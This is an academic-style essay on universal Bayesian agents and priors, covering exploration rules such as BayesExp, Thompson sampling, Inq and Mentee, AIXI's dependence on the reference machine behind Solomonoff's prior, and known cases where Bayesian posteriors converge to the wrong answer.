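Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but when the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon. The threshold gradually falls to zero. In the example with ε = 0.01, settling whether ν is true has an expected gain of about 0.056 nats, so once the threshold is below that, BayesExp must explore rather than leave the question unsettled. Leike reports that BayesExp's shortfall from the optimum, averaged over all steps so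 far, converges to zero if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

Thompson sampling, the rule that kept the gambler testing, also works in general environments if the agent acts on each draw for an effective horizon. Leike proved that its expected shortfall converges to zero in every environment in the class, with no special condition on discounting. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in 100 would be an environment other than ν, which would give the agent a chance to depart from π.

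A third agent, Inq, explores at random, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain from expeditions of various lengths. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that if the agent's horizon is bounded, its shortfall converges to zero with probability one, a stronger guarantee than convergence of its average or expected shortfall. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this in all computable environments, but their result does not apply to Inq because it randomises.

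These guarantees don't cover speed. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared Thompson sampling with an AIXI-like agent on a grid where one tile gave reward, using uniform priors and 50 runs per agent. The Thompson sampling agent collected less reward. It would draw a hypothesis about where the rewarding tile was, walk there and wait, though it could have checked several tiles along the way. If the tile it drew was beyond its planning horizon, it couldn't plan a route there.

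### Real traps

A more serious problem with BayesExp's test of ν is that the agent departs from π even though it assigns 99% probability to getting zero reward forever if it does. This turns out well only because the threat is imaginary. Leike and Hutter had already objected that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues turned this objection into a theorem. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings near-maximal value in the long run. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. They chose that word because a real-world agent that can no longer destroy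 itself can't do much else either.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a certain situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries some risky manoeuvre in it only n − 1 times. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the nth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second, it repeatedly passes up the reward, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do. It must therefore make the nth attempt, and by the same argument it makes infinitely many. If each attempt has at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving them all is zero. With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

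This argument reverses the one for the dogmatic prior. In both cases, the agent cannot rule out a hypothesis that matches all its experience and differs only in what follows an untried action. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI never tries that action because it gives heavy weight to the hypothesis that hell follows. An asymptotically optimal agent must try the action if it might lead to heaven, however little weight that possibility has, because asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment.

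Asymptotic optimality compares an agent's value with the best it could achieve from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it even in an inescapable trap, where all actions are equally bad. Leike credits Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. The dilemma disappears if the environment is *recoverable*, meaning roughly that an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and lose little in the long run. Thompson sampling's average regret per step then converges to zero, under mild conditions on discounting. Without recoverability, no policy can guarantee this. If one of two buttons leads to heaven and the other to hell, and nothing indicates which is which, any rule for choosing between them is disastrous in one of the two possible worlds.

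The theorem concerns infinite time, so an agent could run for a long time before it tries anything fatal. The theorem still makes asymptotic optimality a questionable goal and partly vindicates AIXI. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. How well that works depends on whether AIXI's prior gives the dangers realistic weights.

They proposed a weaker goal that avoids reckless exploration. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from watching, it lets a mentor choose the action, and otherwise it maximises expected reward like AIXI. They proved that the probability of deferring to the mentor converges to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that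 reduced reward by 30 units a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. It deferred in about 7% of steps, while Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq kept exploring until they fell into traps.

Mentee may still fall into a trap when it acts on its own estimates, and it needs a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disasters. Its protection against a dogmatic prior also depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor sometimes departs from π and earns a reward, Mentee learns that the threat was false. But if the mentor always follows π, Mentee can satisfy both guarantees and still believe that any other action leads to hell.

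## The dispute over which universal machine should define simplicity

A dogmatic prior comes from what Leike and Hutter called an unnatural reference machine, but nobody has produced an accepted definition of a natural one. Some researchers have looked for a definition, some argue that the choice hardly matters, and others conclude that no prior is universal in any useful sense.

### Solomonoff's prior

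Ray Solomonoff published the prior in 1964 as a general method for predicting the next item in a sequence, usually a sequence of bits. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, never erasing anything. Instead of a program, it receives fair coin flips. Solomonoff's prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the output begins with x. The flips spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

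M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x

where the sum skips any program that only adds unnecessary bits to a shorter one. The forecast that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Some programs stop writing after a while, so the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and many treatments rescale them.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the prior's appeal with a run of ten zeros. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes six. Both fit the data, but the shorter one gets more weight, so the forecast is another zero. The prior seems to formalize Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

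This prior also covers a huge range of hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Hutter wrote with Samuel Rathmanner, argues that essentially any conceivable natural environment is computable, because a computer can carry out any task that someone can describe precisely. If so, a learner with this prior is never misspecified, because it always gives the truth some positive weight, though that weight may be too low.

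The computer has to be universal, that is, able to imitate any other computer of this kind once it has read a suitable prefix. Each universal machine has its own M, and there are infinitely many such machines. Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that every universal machine's M is a mixture that weights all the hypotheses in the class by some computable rule, and that every such mixture is the M of some universal machine. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing prior weights.

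### The price of a compiler

Suppose machine V has a short program for some hypothesis and machine U doesn't. Since U is universal, there is a fixed string of c bits, a compiler, that makes U behave like V from then on. Any program of ℓ bits for V becomes a program of ℓ + c bits for U. If K stands for the length of the shortest program, then

K_U ≤ K_V + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x)

for every string x. A second compiler, possibly of a very different length, gives the same inequalities with U and V exchanged. This is the invariance theorem.

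If a hypothesis takes 100 bits on V and the compiler takes 20, the hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−100) on V and at least 2^(−120) on U. The weight may be about a million times smaller on U, and the limit on a predictor's extra log loss rises from 100 bits to 120. Those 20 bits are 13.9 nats, equivalent to starting at a million to one against the 60% coin, and overcoming them takes about 690 more flips. A compiler of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, can shrink the weight by a factor of about 10^301 and delay the learner by about 34,400 flips.

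This is harmless for long-run prediction. Over a million observations, 20 bits average 0.00002 bits per observation. If a computable process generates the data, then with probability one both machines' forecasts merge with the true ones, and therefore with each other. Neth calls this the convergence reply to worries about the choice of machine. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. But such sequences have probability zero under every computable process.

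### What the constant can hide

The theorem puts no limit on c. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example, in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a prior probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). The machine can be altered so that the program "0" prints s, and any program that starts with 1 runs its remaining bits on the ordinary machine. The altered machine is still universal, yet it gives s a probability above ½. It can imitate the ordinary machine with a one-bit compiler, but the ordinary machine needs a compiler of about a million bits to imitate it, because that compiler has to contain s.

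The same trick can spoil a forecast after any amount of data. Suppose the program "0" prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and the ordinary machine assigns a probability of 1% to a run of ten zeros. The altered machine assigns that run a probability of ½ + ½ × 0.01 = 0.505, of which 0.5 comes from the program "0". After ten zeros, it assigns a probability of about 99% to the next bit being a one. If the next bit is a zero instead, the program "0" is ruled out, and the two machines' forecasts are identical from then on.

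Over the whole sequence, the altered machine's log loss is only one bit higher than the ordinary machine's. Its loss is about 5.7 bits lower on the first ten zeros, which it expected more strongly, and about 6.7 bits higher on the eleventh bit. The invariance theorem therefore holds comfortably, even though the forecast was badly wrong when someone might have relied on it. A designer could move the switch from the eleventh bit to the ten-billionth without increasing the log loss.

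Neth connects this to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one observed will be blue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler in English, but "all emeralds are grue" is shorter in a language that has a basic word for grue and none for green.

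Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether the machines or the data are chosen first. If someone fixes two machines first, the difference between the two complexities, divided by the length of the data, goes to zero as the data grow. If the data come first, there are machines for which the difference is as large as anyone likes. A defender of the prior can reply that the bad cases require choosing the machine after seeing the data, since nobody could have stored Müller's million tosses in a machine before making them. This is a good reply for predictors, but a machine chosen beforehand could still happen to encode a strong and mistaken expectation.

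Leike and Hutter found that no general invariance theorem can hold for agents. The altered predictor recovered because it received the eleventh bit regardless of its forecast, whereas a dogmatic agent never makes the observation that would correct it.

### Requiring short compilers

One way to exclude bad machines is to require that a machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of these compilers for two machines that mislead AIXI.

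One machine produces the indifference prior, for an agent that lives for m steps. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. The machine reads m random bits and, wherever the bit is 1, swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. The environment receives a random string of actions whatever the agent does, so the agent expects the same total reward from every policy. The other machine produces the dogmatic prior for a policy π, in which a small number ε sets how little weight the ordinary mixture keeps.

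| Bad machine | Bits it needs to run the ordinary machine | Bits the ordinary machine needs to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's machine with a million stored tosses | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Indifference prior, lifetime of m steps | m | enough to describe the ordinary machine and m |
| Dogmatic prior, ε = 0.01 | 7 | enough to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε |

The test catches Müller's machine and, if the agent's lifetime is long, the indifference prior, but it doesn't catch the dogmatic prior. The bound is log₂(1/ε), rounded up, so it is only 20 bits even for ε = 0.000001. That is less than three seven-bit ASCII characters, and compilers between ordinary programming languages are far longer. The reverse compiler is also short if π is a simple policy such as "always do nothing".

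A stricter limit would weaken the threat without removing it. Even a one-bit compiler allows ε = ½. The agent then gives the threat a probability of 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, so departing from π is worth at most one third, and the agent still obeys any π worth more than that. The test also needs a reference machine, and a dogmatic machine would pass if it were the reference. Leike and Hutter concluded that the test only shifts the choice to the reference machine.

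### A random walk over machines

Müller wanted a test that used no reference machine. Once a machine has read a bit of its program, it behaves like some other machine from then on, so random bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. Müller restricted this walk to universal machines. The machine with the stored tosses turns into the ordinary machine as soon as it reads a 1, but the reverse change requires one particular string of about a million bits. This example suggests that unnatural machines are easy to leave and hard to reach. If the walk had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same from one step to the next, those probabilities would be natural weights for the machines.

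Müller proved that no such distribution exists. In one chain of universal machines, each machine imitates the next with a probability that approaches one so fast that the walk may never leave the chain. For example, if the chances of leaving at successive machines were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the walk would stay on the chain forever with probability ½. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

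A more general argument starts by relabelling the outputs of every machine in some computable way, such as exchanging zeros and ones. The relabelled machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did, so a machine and its relabelled version must get the same probability. There are infinitely many relabellings, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities cannot add up to one, so no stationary distribution exists over all machines. Some restricted sets of machines do have one, but relabelling such a set produces another that is equally good. Müller argues that this ambiguity will defeat any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. The argument is persuasive against any test based only on how machines relate to each other, because switching between green and grue is a kind of relabelling. A test that also used facts about the world could escape the argument, but it would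 need a source for those facts.

### Averaging over all machines

A learner could average the priors of all universal machines instead of choosing one. It then needs a hyperprior, which assigns a weight to each machine, and computable weights depend on a choice of programming language just as the original prior did. Averaging over hyperpriors requires another set of weights, which has the same problem.

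Young proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (August 2026) that adding a level that mixes all the universal priors doesn't narrow the choice among them. If each prior gets a positive weight that a computer can approximate from below, the possible mixtures are exactly the universal priors.

Half of this is easy. An average of universal priors still gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so it is universal. For the other half, pick any universal prior ξ, however strange, and let c be some average of all the universal priors. A computer can approximate c from below, so c is one of the hypotheses to which ξ gives weight. Remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale the rest, which leaves another universal prior, ξ′. Then

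ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc

The right-hand side is an average over all the universal priors, because c includes them all. So every universal prior, even the most unreasonable, results from some hyperprior.

Young's construction does help a learner that sees many separate sequences from the same source. After each sequence, the learner updates its hyperprior to give more weight to machines that predicted the sequence well. If the hyperprior initially gives the machine that generates the data a weight of 2^(−50), the total extra log loss is less than 50 bits, however many sequences arrive. Over 10,000 sequences, that averages less than 0.005 bits per sequence. The learner gradually comes to favor a suitable machine, but Young acknowledges that its forecasts for the first few sequences still depend on the initial hyperprior.

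### Agreeing on a machine

Hutter's most recent defence gives up the search for absolute simplicity. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over sequences of any given length. They suggest that people agree on a plain reference machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that everyone can expect others to make. The machine can also read an oracle, which stores all the observer's background information. A hypothesis is then simple if it has a short description given that information. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes a long program on a bare machine but a short one if the oracle contains a copy. Someone who prefers another programming language can put its interpreter in the oracle and include only a pointer to it in each program.

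Ebtekar and colleagues support this with a bound that holds for any data. A rival predictor can beat the universal predictor's log loss by at most the information that the rival's program contains about the data beyond what the oracle holds, plus a constant that depends only on the reference machine. They measure that information by how much the universal predictor's log loss would fall if the oracle also contained the rival's program. If Müller's million tosses came up again, the machine that stores them would win by almost a million bits, but only because its program already contained the results. They also prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to create such information.

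This answer is better than the invariance theorem alone because it explains why the rivals that win by a large margin are ones nobody could have written. It guarantees only that no available rival is much better, not that the forecasts are accurate. It also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge between 0 and 1. If the predictor must choose 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes, the universal predictor is wrong every time on some sequence, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

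An agent's actions are commitments of this kind. A dogmatic prior adds no log loss while the agent obeys it, so people could not tell from the bound that the machine they had agreed on was dogmatic. They would have to check the machine's predictions about actions the agent never takes.

### Accepting only what every machine agrees on

Müller has since taken a different approach. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory that Müller defends, in which reality consists of first-person states and algorithmic probability determines the chance of each next state. In this theory, a claim counts as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, provided that the machine stays the same as the data grow.

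Universal priors are closer to each other than most pairs of probability distributions are. A run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as likely with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time as with a fair coin, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the run. But if two universal machines can imitate each other with 20-bit compilers, the probabilities they assign to any string, however long, differ by a factor of at most about a million.

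The rule removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but it leaves little to say about short sequences. After ten zeros, "the next bit is probably a zero" is true on some machines and false on others, so it isn't a prediction of the theory. The rule leaves even less to say about agents. AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate on every machine, so the rule allows that claim. But hardly any claim about what AIXI will do holds on every machine, because for every computable policy there is a machine on which AIXI behaves almost exactly as that policy prescribes.

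### No computable predictor learns every pattern

So far the dispute has concerned predictors that nobody can run. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that any predictor a computer can run will miss some computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is a value that the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigned a probability of ½ or less. The predictor therefore incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step. But a computer can generate the whole sequence by running the predictor, and a program that does this incurs no loss.

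For example, suppose a learner starts out considering all of a coin's possible biases equally likely. After seeing k ones in n flips, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 on the next flip. Against this learner, Putnam's method, with ties going to 0, produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, the same alternating sequence that defeated Lindley's scientist. Adding "the sequence alternates" to the learner's hypotheses solves that case, but a different sequence defeats the enlarged learner.

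Putnam's proof doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor because the predictor isn't computable. A computer can approximate it by running more programs for longer, but can't compute how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg observes that someone who wants a forecast has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it.

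Defenders of the prior answer the complaint about machine dependence by saying that different machines' forecasts converge, and the complaint about computability by saying that computers can approximate the prior. Neth argues that they can't use both answers, because computable approximations do not always converge with each other. On the alternating sequence, for example, the learner with the evenly spread prior forever gives each next bit a probability near ½, while a learner that includes the alternating hypothesis becomes almost certain of each bit.

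Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor, including the first of these learners, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, because someone can design a universal machine that has emulated only the predictor in question by the time the approximation stops. Defenders must therefore either accept that the choice of machine can matter forever or restrict the convergence theorem to an ideal predictor that no scientist or AI system can use.

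Ebtekar and colleagues describe a more principled approximation that softens the dilemma. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of n bits a 2^(−n) share of the computing time, so a 20-bit program runs about a million times slower than it would alone. This method competes well with every predictor that is both short and fast. They also point out that the sequence that defeats the ideal predictor would take so long to compute that it is unlikely to turn up in practice. However, any computable approximation can be defeated by a sequence that takes only about as long to compute as the approximation itself. Which programs are short also still depends on the machine. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes the same limitation in existing general methods. For example, the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm can learn some complex sequences but not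 others.

### Whether any prior is universal

Sterkenburg's deeper objection, developed in a 2018 thesis and again in March 2026, is that any positive weights would make Solomonoff's predictor reliable, so the preference for short programs plays no part in its success. This objection would apply even if computers could run the predictor. Sterkenburg adds that the same class of priors results if the machine's input comes from almost any other computable random source instead of a fair coin. A program's probability then no longer depends only on its length.

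The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one universal prior over another, and the advice to approximate a universal prior amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Any argument for a particular machine has to come from outside the theory, and is then an argument for a particular assumption about the world, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

Subjectivists, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that rationality requires a person's probabilities to be coherent and to follow Bayes' rule, but doesn't dictate where they start. They think every prior contains assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Even the claim that the world is computable is an assumption, and the statistician Mark Schervish has remarked that nature may not share the computational limits of statisticians. Putnam's proof strongly supports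 the subjectivists' view of priors for learners that a computer can run, since each of them fails on some computable sequence.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that learning needs an assumption that does not come from data. In their example, a function takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to another number in that range, and a learner has seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The 19^16 functions that fit are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0, so a learner that considers all functions equally likely has learned nothing about that value. Past experience with other functions doesn't help either, because the same count applies to which function comes next. They object that a theory that leaves the prior open gives no guidance here. A preference for accessible hypotheses does give guidance, and it predicts almost as well as any predictor the learner could have used.

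The two sides are thus closer than they seem, at least about prediction. Both accept that every learner starts from a bias, but they disagree about whether accessibility is a good enough reason to choose a particular one. The argument from accessibility is weaker for an agent, because the hypothesis that departing from a simple policy will be punished is easy to describe. Even an ordinary machine gives this hypothesis positive weight, and the choice of machine determines whether that weight is large enough to keep the agent following the policy.

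## Priors that cover every possibility and still converge on the wrong answer

A universal prior can give positive weight to every computable hypothesis because there are only countably many, meaning that they can be numbered one, two, three and so on. A statistician who doesn't want to assume that the truth is computable may prefer a prior over every distribution. But there are uncountably many distributions, and a prior can give positive weight to at most countably many of them, because fewer than ten can have a weight above 1/10, fewer than a hundred can have a weight above 1/100, and so on.

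The usual substitute is *full support*, meaning the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of every distribution, though not necessarily to the distribution itself. The uniform prior over a coin's bias has this property. Full support guarantees learning for coins and dice, but not when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates around the truth unless the truth lies in an exceptional set to which the prior gives probability zero. If the class is countable and every hypothesis has positive weight, that set can't contain any of them, so there are no exceptions. Changing the reference machine doesn't affect this argument, because it never reduces a positive weight to zero. The hypotheses do have to make different predictions, because no amount of data can distinguish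 between two that predict the same thing.

In an uncountable class, a set with probability zero can be very large. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of a learner who is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time. Doob's theorem holds for this learner, but every other bias is an exception. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (Bariletto, Flores and Walker, 2025) points out that the theorem doesn't identify the exceptions, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular truth is one of them.

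David Freedman proved in 1963 that full support removes the exceptions if the number of possible outcomes is finite. The 60% coin shows why. Under the evenly spread prior, the biases between 0.58 and 0.62 have a total weight of 0.04, which gives them a fixed initial handicap of ln 25, or 3.2 nats. None of them loses more than 0.00085 nats per flip on average relative to the true bias, while a bias of 0.5 loses 0.02. The group therefore eventually overtakes 0.5 and every bias further from the truth.

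### A posterior that settles on the wrong distribution

With infinitely many outcomes, a prior can put the hypotheses near the truth at a disadvantage that grows faster than the evidence in their favour. Freedman showed in 1963 that for any two distributions on the whole numbers, there is a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the first, yet whose posterior converges to the second when the data come from the first. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) describes his construction, which uses one sequence of hypotheses that approaches the truth, with weights that shrink very fast, and another that approaches the wrong answer. The example below replaces the second sequence with a single hypothesis, as Freedman did in a 1965 sequel.

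Suppose someone repeatedly counts how many flips of a fair coin it takes to get a head. The count is k with probability 2^(−k), a geometric distribution. The wrong hypothesis, Q, is the geometric distribution for a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. The other hypotheses are P₁, P₂ and so on, where P_m has the true proportions for counts up to m but gives higher counts zero probability. P_m approaches the truth as m grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth contains some of these hypotheses. The prior gives P_m a weight of e^(−4^m), which leaves about 98% for Q.

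Q's log-likelihood is lower than the truth's by an average of 0.288 nats per count. Any count above m rules out P_m. The largest of n counts is usually close to log₂ n, so the remaining hypotheses have an m of about log₂ n or more, and prior weights of about e^(−n²) or less. Their log prior weights are roughly n² nats below Q's, and the data favor them over Q by only about 0.288n nats. After 1,000 counts, the largest is typically about 10. P₁₀ then fits the data about 289 nats better than Q, but its log prior weight is more than a million nats lower. With probability one, the posterior probability of Q converges to 1.

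Less extreme weights would have avoided this. If the weight of P_m were proportional to 2^(−m), the survivors after 1,000 counts would have started only about 7 nats behind, and the posterior would converge to the truth.

This class is countable, but it doesn't contain the truth, which is only the limit of some of its members. The example therefore falls between a prior that gives the truth too little weight and a misspecified model. Countability protects a learner only if the truth is in the class.

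### What "typical" failure means

Some statisticians objected that Freedman had to know the truth to build the bad prior. He answered them in the 1965 paper with a theorem about all pairs of truths and priors on the whole numbers. For a typical pair, the posterior doesn't settle on anything. As data accumulate, the expected posterior probability of any region of the space of distributions, however far from the truth, comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

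"Typical" here is a topological term, meaning that the exceptions form a *meagre* set, a union of countably many pieces, each so sparse that every region contains a smaller region free of it. The proof starts with priors over finitely many hypotheses, of which only Q allows every outcome. Each of the others rules out some outcome that will eventually occur, so after finitely many observations Q has all the posterior probability. Such priors exist arbitrarily close to any prior, and Freedman extended the failure from them to all but a meagre set of pairs.

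*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) accordingly calls inconsistency the rule rather than the exception when there are infinitely many outcomes. But topological size can differ completely from probability. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the bit sequences in which the long-run frequency of ones is ½ form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. Freedman's theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often statisticians' analyses fail. Statisticians can also deliberately choose priors that are consistent for this problem.

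However, a computer can calculate some of these bad priors. In *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) proved that every region of Freedman's space of pairs contains a computable prior and a computable truth for which the posterior is inconsistent. They also partly answered the question that Doob left open. With the priors they construct, the posterior converges to every truth that is Schnorr random, meaning roughly that no computable test can single it out as atypical of the prior. The posterior can also converge to truths that aren't Schnorr random. For example, a bias of exactly 0.6 isn't random relative to the evenly spread prior, because a computable test can single it out, but the posterior still concentrates around it.

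### Failures with standard priors

Persi Diaconis and Freedman published a less artificial example in 1986. The learner estimates a quantity θ from measurements with symmetric errors of unknown shape. The prior for the shape is a symmetric version of the *Dirichlet process*, a standard prior over distributions that Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. A Dirichlet process starts from a guess H and gives it the weight of α observations. It can have full support, but every distribution it generates is discrete, so a learner using it expects some exact values to recur.

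Continuous measurements don't recur, and for any proposed θ, at most one pair of errors will be exact mirror images. The learner therefore sees almost none of the repetition it needs to learn the shape of the errors, so it judges each θ almost as if the errors followed H.

Suppose H is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and the true value of θ is 0. The true errors cluster tightly around −2 and 2, equally often. Under the Cauchy curve, 1.73 and −1.73 each fit the data better than 0 by an average of 0.22 nats per measurement. After 100 evenly split measurements, the data favour each of them over 0 by a factor of nearly five billion. An excess of two measurements on one side favours the wrong answer on that side over the other by almost 200 to 1. The side with the excess keeps changing, so the posterior switches between the two wrong answers forever. If H were a normal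 curve, the best fit would be the mean, and the learner would find θ.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a similar failure and reports having seen it in practice as a reviewer. The learner estimates a whole continuous distribution, starting from a guess H that is given weight α. If α is fixed, H's share of the estimate after n observations is α/(α + n), which shrinks to zero. An analyst unsure how much to trust H might also put a prior on α. Observations from a continuous distribution don't repeat, and the lack of repeats then counts as evidence for a large α. The chance that ten observations are all different is 1 in 3.6 million with α = 1, but 65% with α = 100.

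The learner's estimate of α therefore keeps growing with n, and the prior on α determines how fast. Linero proved that the posterior settles on a fixed blend of the truth and H:

| Prior on α | Share of the truth | Share of H |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal (light tail) | 100% | 0% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 68% | 32% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 34% | 66% |
| Half-Cauchy (heavy tail) | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the learner returns to its initial guess as the data grow without limit. Linero concludes only that analysts shouldn't use Bayes' rule to learn α with this model. They could still learn it by choosing the α that best predicts held-out observations. They could also smooth each discrete value into a small continuous curve, which removes this source of inconsistency.

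### Schwartz's condition and Barron's counterexample

In the 1960s Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules out these failures. Her condition is that the truth is in the *KL support* of the prior, which means that for every δ above zero, the prior gives positive weight to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below δ. The geometric example violates this condition because no hypothesis in the class has a divergence below Q's, which is 0.288. Each P_m has infinite divergence because it gives probability zero to outcomes that occur. The Dirichlet process violates the condition too, because it produces discrete distributions, which give probability zero to almost every value that a continuous distribution produces.

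KL support works for the same reason that full support works for coins. Suppose a group of hypotheses has total prior weight w and each has a divergence from the truth below δ. After n observations, the log of the group's prior-weighted likelihood is at most about δn + ln(1/w) nats below the log-likelihood of the truth. KL support allows δ to be as small as necessary, and ln(1/w) doesn't grow with n, so the group eventually gets more posterior weight than any alternatives whose log-likelihood falls below the truth's at a steady rate. KL support isn't necessary for recovery, since the geometric example with the less extreme weights recovers without it.

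Schwartz's theorem guarantees that the posterior concentrates on distributions that are close to the truth in the weak sense. For a continuous quantity, these distributions give roughly the right probability to any fixed interval, but their densities, which describe how probability is spread within intervals, may still be badly wrong.

Andrew Barron gave an example in 1988 in which the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior weight goes to a family of smooth densities that includes the uniform one, and the other half goes to jagged densities. For each whole number N, Barron divided the range into 2N² equal intervals. A jagged density equals 2 on half of these intervals and 0 on the rest. The jagged densities for each N have a total prior weight proportional to 1/N², split equally among them.

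A jagged density that covers all n observations has a likelihood 2^n times that of the uniform density. If N is well above n, the observations mostly fall in different intervals, and a fraction of about 2^(−n) of the jagged densities covers them all. These two factors cancel, leaving the total weight of the levels above n. That weight shrinks like 1/n, so the jagged densities have a handicap of about ln n nats.

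The smooth densities have a much larger handicap. The smooth density with parameter θ loses θ nats per observation, and its prior density is proportional to e^(−1/θ), so its handicap after n observations is nθ + 1/θ. This is smallest at θ = 1/√n, where it equals 2√n. After 10,000 observations, the smooth family's handicap is about 200 nats, with some random variation, while the jagged family's is only about 9. The posterior probability of the jagged densities therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, even though each of them assigns zero probability to half the range. This does little harm to a learner that only makes predictions, because the average of the jagged densities is nearly uniform.

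Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, call Barron's example the only known failure of its kind under KL support. They prove that his model is consistent at every density in it except the uniform one. They also study a broader class of models, in which the average log-likelihood advantage over the truth stays bounded. For the posterior to fail to converge on the true density in such a model, it must keep favouring hypotheses whose likelihood after n observations exceeds the truth's by a factor of about e^(γn), for some positive γ, and whose prior weight is about e^(−γn). In Barron's example, these quantities are 2^n and 2^(−n). Bariletto and Walker argue that nobody could arrange such a match without knowing the truth.

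Their argument makes Barron's example much less worrying, but it assumes KL support, so it does not cover the Dirichlet process failures. A prior may also fail when the truth is an ordinary one. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* uses Diaconis and Freedman's results for a different prior to suggest that the prior it studies may fail only when every outcome is a fair coin flip. Giving that case positive prior probability would restore consistency there, by Doob's theorem, but might destroy it elsewhere.

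### Must a Bayesian expect to succeed?

Belot argues that convergence theorems like Doob's are a liability for Bayesianism as an account of rationality. A learner might see an endless sequence of bits, one at a time, and have to judge whether the ones will eventually stop. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever finite data the learner has seen, some continuations would raise the probability of "yes" to at least ½ and others would lower it below ½.

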